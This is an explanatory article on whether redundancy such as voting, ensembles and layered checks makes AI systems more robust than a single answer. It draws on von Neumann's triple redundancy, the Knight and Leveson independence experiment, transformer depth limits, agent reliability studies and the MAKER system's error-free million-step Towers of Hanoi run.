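# Single-pass reasoning and redundancy: robustness to unfamiliar inputs and adversarial prompts

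## Forward passes, redundancy and two kinds of unfamiliar input

Redundancy is the use of extra parts, attempts or checks that a system does not need when everything goes right. Engineers have long built it into aircraft, railway signals and computers so that one fault does not bring down the whole system, and researchers now apply it to AI. A typical AI system puts a question to a model once and acts on the answer. If that answer is wrong, nothing else in the system can catch it. Some researchers argue that this limits robustness, meaning how well a system works on inputs unlike those used to train and test it. They think reliability has to come from the design around the model, which might take a vote among several samples, use several different models, search through alternatives or run a series of checks. Whether such a design works depends largely on whether its redundant parts fail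 on different inputs or on the same ones. Engineers ran into that problem with vacuum tubes in the 1950s and with software in the 1980s, and their results apply surprisingly well to AI.

### Forward passes and single-pass systems

A neural network is a large mathematical function arranged in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Modular's *How does LLM inference work*, a handbook for engineers, describes the stages. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers then process these lists, typically by mixing information across tokens and then transforming each token separately. Finally, the model produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses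 those scores to pick the next token, usually at random but with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.

Each pass yields one token, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes. Sebastian Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* describes the loop, in which the model generates a token, adds it to the input and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Without that randomness, there would be no point in sampling a model twice. A wrong step early in an answer also becomes part of the input for every later step.

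Here, "single-pass system" means a system that acts on one sampled answer with no independent second attempt or check, even if that answer took thousands of forward passes to write. An obvious objection is that reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, seem to check themselves. They reach an answer, go back over it and try another route, which could seem to count as a second attempt.

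Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this checking achieves in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 pieces of written reasoning from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to mark every point where a candidate answer appeared. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

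These results come from mathematics problems and models from 2025, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. They don't show that long reasoning is useless, because the working before the first answer is a separate matter, and the models spent more of their tokens on it in the harder problem sets. But the later checking is a poor substitute for a fresh attempt, probably because the first answer is already in the input when the model goes back over the problem.

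### Distribution shift and adversarial inputs

An input can be unfamiliar to a model in two ways. The first is distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. This happens, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when customers start asking about a product that did not exist when training ended. Inputs outside the range of the training data are called out-of-distribution. They may be hard, but nobody chose them for their difficulty.

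An adversarial input is one that somebody chose or built because the model fails on it. For language models, this is usually an adversarial prompt, which is text written or optimized to make the model do something its designer or user did not intend. The attacker may try thousands of variants and keep the one that works. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it.

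The distinction matters because an error rate always depends on the particular stream of inputs. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop gave evidence that the failures of ordinary programs occur in contiguous regions of the space of possible inputs. How long such a program runs before failing depends on the path its inputs take through that space. Distribution shift may move the inputs into a failure region or away from one, while an attacker deliberately searches for one.

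Even random search is effective at finding rare failures. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000. A user who sends one ordinary request is unlikely to trigger a failure. An attacker who sends 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of triggering at least one, and an attacker who learns from near misses will usually succeed sooner. If the attacker can then reuse the input that worked, the original failure rate hardly matters.

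### Forms of redundancy in AI systems

Redundant AI systems combine extra work in several ways, and many combine more than one:

- Repeated samples. The same model answers the same question several times, and the system returns the most frequent answer. This helps when a wrong answer was an unlucky draw. It does little when the model gives the same wrong answer on most runs.
- Different models. Several models answer, and the system combines their outputs. Here the hope is that models with different training make different mistakes, though Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, caution that language-model agents often share training data and biases and so are not independent voters.
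- Altered copies of the input. The system makes several versions of a prompt, for instance by changing or deleting characters at random, and votes over the model's responses. The target is an attack that works only with its exact wording.
- Longer reasoning or search. The system spends more computation on one decision, by writing more working or by examining many possible continuations before it commits, as a Go program does when it reads ahead.
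- Layered checks. One component screens the request, another the answer, and sometimes a further one watches what the model does. An attack has to get past all of them. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and miss them independently, only 1% get through.

An ensemble is a set of models or samples whose outputs a system combines into one. The older engineering literature has similar categories. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish spatial redundancy, which uses several physical copies of a part, from temporal redundancy, which repeats the same computation later. Repeated sampling resembles temporal redundancy and shares its weakness, because repeating a computation corrects for a temporary disturbance but does not fix a permanent defect.

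### Voting with unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give dependable results when each of its components sometimes misfires. One of his answers was to feed the same data to three identical machines and take the majority result.

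Suppose each machine errs with probability η, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when at least two of the three machines err, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. If η is 10%, exactly two machines can err in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, for a total of 2.7%. All three err 0.1% of the time. The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, a little over a quarter of one machine's error rate.

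Von Neumann also allowed for errors in the voter. If the voter misfires with probability ε, the error becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). A voter that misfires 1% of the time raises the error from 2.8% to 3.7%, and once ε reaches one in six, no amount of repeated triplication keeps errors under control. To reduce errors further, von Neumann replaced each single wire with a large bundle, so that no single component determined the result. With components that misfire 0.5% of the time, a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need everything replicated about 14,000 times to run eight hours between errors.

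Von Neumann's analysis assumed that a component's error probability stays constant, whatever the input and whatever came before. He called this "an unrealistic assumption" but did not address the harder problem of error probabilities that vary. It is a bad assumption for AI systems too, because some questions are much harder than others and an unfamiliar one may be hard for every model.

Computer engineers adopted the scheme as triple modular redundancy. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) wrote the same formula in terms of success: if each copy works with probability R, the vote works with probability 3R² − 2R³. They pointed out that voting doesn't improve reliability when R is below one half. In their example, a computer has a 37% chance of lasting through its task, and by the formula, three such computers with a vote have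 a 31% chance. Dividing the computer into 67 modules, triplicating each one and voting after each raises the chance to 95%, with about 3.2 times the equipment. Voting works better on small modules because each copy is more likely to work. Language-model systems that vote on every step of a long task rely on the same reasoning.

Two copies can also help by detecting faults. As Flad and colleagues explain, a difference between their outputs reveals a fault but doesn't show which output is right, so something else has to take over.

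### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Triplicating hardware guards against tubes that burn out, but not against a mistake in the program, because all three copies of the program contain it. N-version programming was meant to address such mistakes by having separate teams write their own programs from one specification and having the system vote on the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the method's history, dates the idea to 1978. The method relied on the assumption that people who work independently make independent mistakes.

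*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption statistically. Multi-version programming was already in use outside the laboratory by then. A pair of programs ran in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used another pair around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

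Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to determine from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not remove common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program.

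Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the number would have been about 127, by Shape of Code's calculation from the individual failure rates. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the inputs, and eight failed on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with far more than the 99% confidence they required.

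The students' mistakes help to explain the result. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases on a computer. More than one programmer forgot the case in which the angle is 180 degrees when checking whether three points lie on a line. Shared schooling was at most part of the cause, since the common faults Knight and Leveson examined turned up at both universities. Some inputs were also hard enough that programs failed on them together without sharing a fault. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written nearly five years after the first results, reported that many coincident failures came from faults with no obvious connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs.

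Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students had blamed the result on student programmers and a casual development process. In their reply, Knight and Leveson could cite a NASA-led study of 20 other programs, which also found that failures were not independent. Those programs had been developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured.

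Voting did improve reliability in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed at a rate of 0.0007, and the average three-program vote at 0.00004, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply a rate of about 0.000001 for the average trio, an improvement of more than six hundredfold. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated how safe the system was.

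Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models in total, and had them write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The overlap persisted across languages and agents. Among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agents and both had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

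Three-way voting again helped, cutting the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program, wrong on 10,469 inputs, accounts for 218 of the 387, and a vote easily removes its failures because the other two members do not share them. The worst trio still failed on 419 inputs, because voting did not remove the mistake that several programs had in common.

### What shared failures do to a vote

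Von Neumann's formula can account for shared failures. If three members are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and 4 of those 10 percentage points are failures that all three share, the vote is certain to be wrong on 4% of inputs. On the other 96%, each member errs independently with probability 0.06 / 0.96, or 6.25%, and the formula gives a vote error of 1.12%. The vote's total error rate is therefore 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0112, or about 5.1%. That is about half the error rate of one member, but nearly twice the 2.8% that fully independent errors would give.

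If each member is right only 40% of the time and their errors are fully independent, the vote is right 35% of the time. Redundancy lowers accuracy in this case, and adding more members lowers it further.

| Members of the vote | One member wrong | Three-way vote wrong | Five-way vote wrong | Limit with very many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Same error rate, 4 points shared by all | 10% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4% |
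| Independent errors, each right 40% of the time | 60% | 65% | 68% | 100% |

The formula counts any two wrong members as a wrong result, which is correct for yes-or-no outputs. When a question has many possible answers, the wrong members may disagree with each other, and in a larger ensemble the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. The threshold of one half is therefore less strict for a language model answering an open question than for the circuits Lyons and Vanderkulk considered, unless the members favour the same wrong answer.

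Distribution shift can hurt a vote by lowering the members' accuracy below the level at which voting helps, or by increasing the share of inputs on which all the members fail together. Measurements on ordinary data may not show which of these has happened or how severe it is.

Failure rates measured on random inputs don't predict how often an ensemble will fail against an attacker. Knight and Leveson drew their million inputs at random. At the average trio's failure rate of 0.00004, someone who could run the programs freely would need about 25,000 random tries to find an input on which the vote fails. In the example with shared failures, the 5.1% is also an average over random inputs. An attacker who finds one of the 4 in 100 inputs on which every member fails can send it repeatedly, and adding members that share that failure doesn't help.

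## The argument that a single pass limits robustness

Supporters of redundancy argue that a single attempt is unreliable in ways that better training may not fix. They give three reasons, which people often conflate: one forward pass can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work, errors accumulate over a long answer, and a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one. These reasons apply to different systems, and some are stronger than others.

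### The limit on serial computation

Some problems split into parts that can be solved at the same time, while others must be solved in order because each step needs the result of the one before. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, suits problems that split. In one forward pass, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, and only its layers run in sequence. A longer input adds parallel computation but no extra layers.

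In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem by proving that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Depth is the number of logic gates on the longest path from input to output. As the input grows, such a circuit may get wider but not deeper. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, one pass therefore cannot reliably solve systems of linear equations, decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied, or solve general planning problems.

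The theorem concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases easily. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as a language model does whenever it writes more than one token.

Merrill and Sabharwal took up that case a year later. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) asks how much a transformer gains from a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that it writes before its answer. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

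- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the transformer gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

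These results show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer. They don't show that training will find them.

Redundancy does not remove the limit. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that running a transformer any fixed number of times and combining the outputs with another simple computation still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. A majority vote over five or fifty immediate answers is one such procedure, so it has the same limit as a single answer on problems that need more serial steps than a circuit of that depth allows.

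He and colleagues tested this on a task for which theory predicts the maximum accuracy. A regular icosahedron has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. Given a list of these rotations, the model must find the single rotation with the same effect as the whole list. On long lists, a fixed-depth circuit should do no better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60, or 1.7%. Small transformers that learned to write down the running result after every rotation were right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks that wrote down no running results could keep track of about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

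Full-sized models also relied on written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of lists of four rotations with its full chain of thought and at most 3% without it. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered four reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The mathematics result is weaker evidence for the theory, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems at best. A model that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do badly without it even on problems that one pass could in principle solve.

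The limit therefore applies to systems that answer at once. He and colleagues mention Jev, a model that returns its probabilities in one pass and is meant for jobs such as classification, routing and screening. They expect one pass to be enough for those jobs. But the limit is only a weak objection to a single-pass system that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Such a system needs a longer chain of steps to solve a serial problem, and extra copies that answer immediately don't provide one.

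### How errors accumulate

A longer chain also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step is right with probability 99.9% and a single error ruins the result. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, the model would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument about individual tokens in 2023 and concluded that models that write one token after another are doomed.

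The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object mainly to the first assumption. Most tokens in a text follow from grammar or from what the text has already established. A few "key tokens", such as a factual claim or a logical connective, determine whether the answer is right. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens, they put its chance of being correct at roughly

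(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest. They argue that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, so that only the first factor matters.

Their main evidence comes from other researchers, who compared how well a model predicts each token when given a long stretch of preceding text and when given a short one. The longer context made a substantial difference for about 9% of tokens in natural text. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated closely with its performance on other tasks, while how well it predicted the rest had almost no relation to that performance.

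This is a good objection to treating every token alike, but it doesn't by itself remove the exponential decay. If key tokens are always 9% of the text, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly. The slower-than-exponential decay in *Beyond Exponential Decay* requires k to grow more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but elsewhere they describe the ratio of k to n as "small and stable", which would make k proportional to n.

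The difference is large. The table starts with an answer of 1,000 tokens, including 90 key tokens that are each wrong 1% of the time. The other tokens are assumed never to be wrong. The table then shows an answer ten times as long.

| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance correct at 1,000 tokens | Chance correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 40% | 0.01% |
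| With the square root of length | 285 | 40% | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 40% | 30% |
| Not at all beyond 90 | 90 | 40% | 40% |

Finding out which row describes real models takes measurement, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The answer probably varies with the task. A long essay may depend on a few early decisions. In a puzzle where every move has to be right, all the moves are key, and the simple exponential calculation is a reasonable first estimate unless something, such as a vote on each step, corrects errors along the way.

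The key-token account also helps explain why long wrong answers can read well. A slip in wording usually has no further effect, but after a wrong key token, the model tends to continue in a way that fits the mistake, so the answer is fluent and coherent even though it is wrong.

### Accuracy, consistency and confidence

A benchmark score helps only a little when someone has to decide whether to trust a single answer from a system, because it gives the share of answers that are right but doesn't show which ones. In 2024 a chatbot that New York City had set up for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Each journalist saw only one answer, so none of them could tell that the answers disagreed.

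Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure what an accuracy score leaves out. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. The models ran as agents, meaning systems that use tools and take actions. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that earlier checking had found free of errors.

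Each agent attempted every task five times. The experimenters also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data the tools returned. They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, and on GAIA hardly at all. The later conference version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which covers 15 models, reaches the same conclusion.

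Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, was low for every model. The metric is strict, since a task gets full marks only if all five attempts end the same way, and a task with four successes and one failure scores no better than one with three and two. Even so, the low scores mean that many tasks had mixed results, although the experimenters had turned off random token choice wherever the model allowed it. Small numerical differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can be enough to change what an agent does.

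When a system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, running it only once is a problem, but a second run is informative. An agent that fails the task every time would look perfectly consistent, so comparing its runs would not reveal the failure.

The agent's own confidence is another possible warning sign. After each agent had finished, Rabanser and colleagues asked how confident it was and assessed the replies for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the extent to which successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on everything and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the failures.

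Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. When a single answer is wrong, it often carries a weak sign of the error, and gains in accuracy haven't reliably made that sign stronger. The study tested only confidence that the agents reported after the fact. Other signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, might work better.

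Newer models show a similar gap on much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge and tested 18 models on them. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

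The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With four tries allowed, all five could solve every family, so they had the ability these questions require but did not always use it.

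The percentages don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected their questions for difficulty. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The test is better evidence that a model's accuracy and consistency can differ than of how often models fail on simple requests. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less there than on text, and a model that has misread a picture can reason at length from the wrong description.

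### Self-correction within one chain of reasoning

If a model could detect and correct its own mistakes as it works, a single attempt would include a check for errors. The evidence on whether models can do this looks contradictory at first.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, damaged the reasoning of nine open-weight models and watched whether they recovered. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine models had solved, and interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points. In some cases they inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated line of thought. In others they added a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters, let another model write one step, or paraphrased all the reasoning so far. The model then continued from there eight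 times.

In most cases the models recovered on nearly every problem, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. However, inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the remaining reasoning of most models more than twice as long.

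Von Recum and colleagues attribute the recovery largely to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention.

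The evidence that doubt causes models to recover is suggestive but incomplete. Paraphrasing a chain changes more than its hedging, and doubt was only slightly more common in the chains that ended correctly. A more direct test added the word "Wait" after the interruption on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems with a correct majority by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the timing, when the inserted text was an unrelated line of thought. The gain was less than one point when the inserted text was a wrong reasoning step, but the models already recovered from those so often that there was little room for improvement.

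Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models rarely overturn their first answer. They also trained two models on worked solutions that either stopped at the first answer or continued through several rounds of checking. Models trained on the most checking were about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed only 0.3 points. The eight reasoning models in their main study also did more checking on easy problems than on hard ones, where it would have been more useful.

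The two studies examine different errors. Von Recum and colleagues inserted mistakes into otherwise correct reasoning on problems the model could solve. The correct earlier steps were usually still there, and the inserted text often contradicted them. Kang and colleagues studied mistakes the models had made themselves. Such a mistake follows from the model's own reasoning, so it may not contradict anything else in the chain, and whatever caused it still affects the model when it checks its answer. Engineers distinguish temporary disturbances from permanent defects, and a single chain of reasoning is good at recovering from a disturbance but much worse at finding a defect in itself.

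In one test, von Recum and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and let either that model or the much larger QwQ-32B finish it. Most of the small model's answers were correct on 65% of problems, and most of QwQ-32B's were correct on 97%. When the small model finished QwQ-32B's reasoning, the figure was 67%. Success depended far more on the ability of the model doing the correcting than on the quality of the reasoning it inherited.

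### From a check to redundant copies

A single-pass system therefore needs some check from outside the first attempt, at least where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The strongest reasons are that repeated runs give inconsistent answers and that models are poor at correcting themselves. The limit on serial computation matters mainly for systems that don't write out intermediate steps, and compounding error matters most for tasks in which every step must be correct.

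A vote among redundant samples cannot remove an error that appears in all of them, so redundancy does not necessarily provide the check that a single pass lacks. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute such shared errors to gaps in knowledge, whereas reasoning errors tend to vary between samples. They have no method for predicting which kind of error a question will produce.

He and colleagues point out that a model grading reasoning in one pass can check it if each step follows simply from earlier ones. If the model is given only the conclusion of a long serial calculation, it can't verify that conclusion unless it could have solved the problem in one pass itself.

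Arbuzov and colleagues' formula for the benefit of several samples treats extra samples as if they came with a way to check which one is right. For three independent samples that are each wrong 10% of the time, it gives an error rate of 0.1%, which is the probability that all three are wrong. By von Neumann's formula, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question would still be wrong 2.8% of the time. To reach 0.1%, the system would need a way to recognize the right answer when only one of the three samples has it.

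## Voting on every step of a million-step puzzle

A long task in which every step has to be right is a demanding test of redundancy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a task of more than a million steps to a small language model that gets about one step in 450 wrong. Their system, MAKER, voted on every step and finished without a mistake.

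### One call for each move

The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, describes an earlier Apple study in which reasoning models wrote out the whole solution. The models did well with few disks but failed completely beyond about eight.

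MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes that position to the next call.

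No call includes the working from earlier calls, so a confused passage in one reply can't affect later ones. But if the system accepts a wrong position, every later call starts from it. With an error rate of 0.22% per move and no voting, the model would make about 2,300 mistakes over the whole puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that a few lines of code solve Towers of Hanoi perfectly. They chose the puzzle because the right answer to every step is known and the length is easy to adjust, which makes it a convenient test of whether a language model can carry out a long plan.

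### The lead-by-k rule

For each move, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. To find how often the right answer wins, suppose that each sample gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer with probability 1 − p. The vote is then a gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one is a fixed amount ahead.

Take k = 3, and consider one particular sequence of votes that ends with five right and two wrong. Its probability is p^5 × (1 − p)^2. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^5 × p^2. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^3 times as likely as the second. The ratio is the same for every such pair, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. For any k, the right answer is therefore (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win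 as the wrong one. One of them must eventually win, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 0.99 and k is 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves. Over the whole puzzle, that means about one expected error and a 34% chance of finishing with none. Raising k to 4 cuts the expected number of errors to about 0.01. Each increase of 1 in k divides the error rate by about 99, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

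The rule also needs few extra samples, because it takes them only when the first three disagree. With the 0.22% error rate, the first three votes agree on the right answer for 99.3% of moves, so the average is barely more than three votes per move. A majority vote among three samples would use almost as many but, by von Neumann's formula, would leave about 15 errors in the puzzle, compared with an expected 0.01 under the lead-by-3 rule.

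As with a majority vote, the gain disappears when the model is more often wrong than right. If p is 0.4 and all the wrong samples agree, requiring a lead of 3 lowers the chance of success from 40% to about 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 lowers it to less than 2%. A larger margin makes the vote better at finding the model's most frequent answer, which is wrong in this case. The formula underestimates the chance of success when wrong samples split their votes among several answers.

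### The choice of model and the cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random moves and calculated the smallest k that would give each a 95% chance of finishing without an error. The table shows five of the models, with the paper's projected costs. The average number of votes per move comes from the paper's formula, approximately k / (2p − 1).

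| Model | Error rate per move | Lead required (k) | Average votes per move | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | 6.5 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | 3.0 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | 3.0 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | 101 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | 19 | $71,200 |

The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini but would have cost almost three times as much. Apart from the open models, gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token, but it would have needed about 100 votes for every move. Voting could not help Llama-3.2-3B because it got every sampled move wrong. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because the service that ran gpt-oss-20B was less dependable.

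In the full run, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The same votes would have solved the puzzle under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes.

The method depends on keeping the steps small. Lyons and Vanderkulk found that triplicating small modules works far better than triplicating a whole computer, and the same holds here. If each call made 1,000 moves at the same error rate per move, only about 11% of calls would be entirely right, and the system would have to sample many times before enough of them matched. By MAKER's cost formula, the puzzle would cost about six times as much with 1,000 moves per call, and more than two billion times as much with 10,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume the model's error rate doesn't rise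 as its working gets longer.

### Discarding suspicious responses

MAKER also discards any response that exceeds 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format, and samples again instead of counting it. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They reason that a very long or malformed reply to such a simple request usually means the model became confused.

In one example, the model counted disk 2 as free to move, overlooking that it lay under disk 1. The model then found three legal moves where the procedure guaranteed exactly one. It kept going over the contradiction until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas one of the shortest correct responses took 256. About one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones.

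Long responses were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped more by reducing correlated failures. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had been equally difficult, they would have expected one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. They found many more when they allowed long responses and used a program that repaired formatting mistakes. Rejecting those responses reduced the number.

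Separate samples of the same prompt are independent draws, but they tend to fail on the same moves because p varies from one move to another. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error on each of a million moves. Two votes would then both be wrong on about one move. If 100 of those moves instead had an error rate of 50%, the average error rate would rise only to about 0.105%, but two votes would both be wrong on about 26 moves. A low average error rate can therefore hide the few moves on which a vote is likely to fail.

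A preliminary test found no sign of this problem. Two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. But each run had about 22 errors, so the test could reveal only a large overlap and would probably miss a handful of difficult moves in a million.

The full run contained at least one of them, step 10,241, where MAKER needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some responses treated the first disk in a list as the top one and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was actually disk 2. Some of these responses put disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others put it at the end, so the votes for one illegal move were split between two answers. Red-flagging removed neither answer, because the program checked that all 20 disks appeared exactly once but did not check that the move was legal. The right answer eventually got the three-vote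 lead it needed, and samples drawn afterwards favoured it more strongly.

### What the method requires

MAKER's success depended on two conditions. The first was a known way to divide the task into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division and the procedure, so the model only had to execute a plan. They distinguish execution from insight, meaning finding a plan, and many useful tasks need both.

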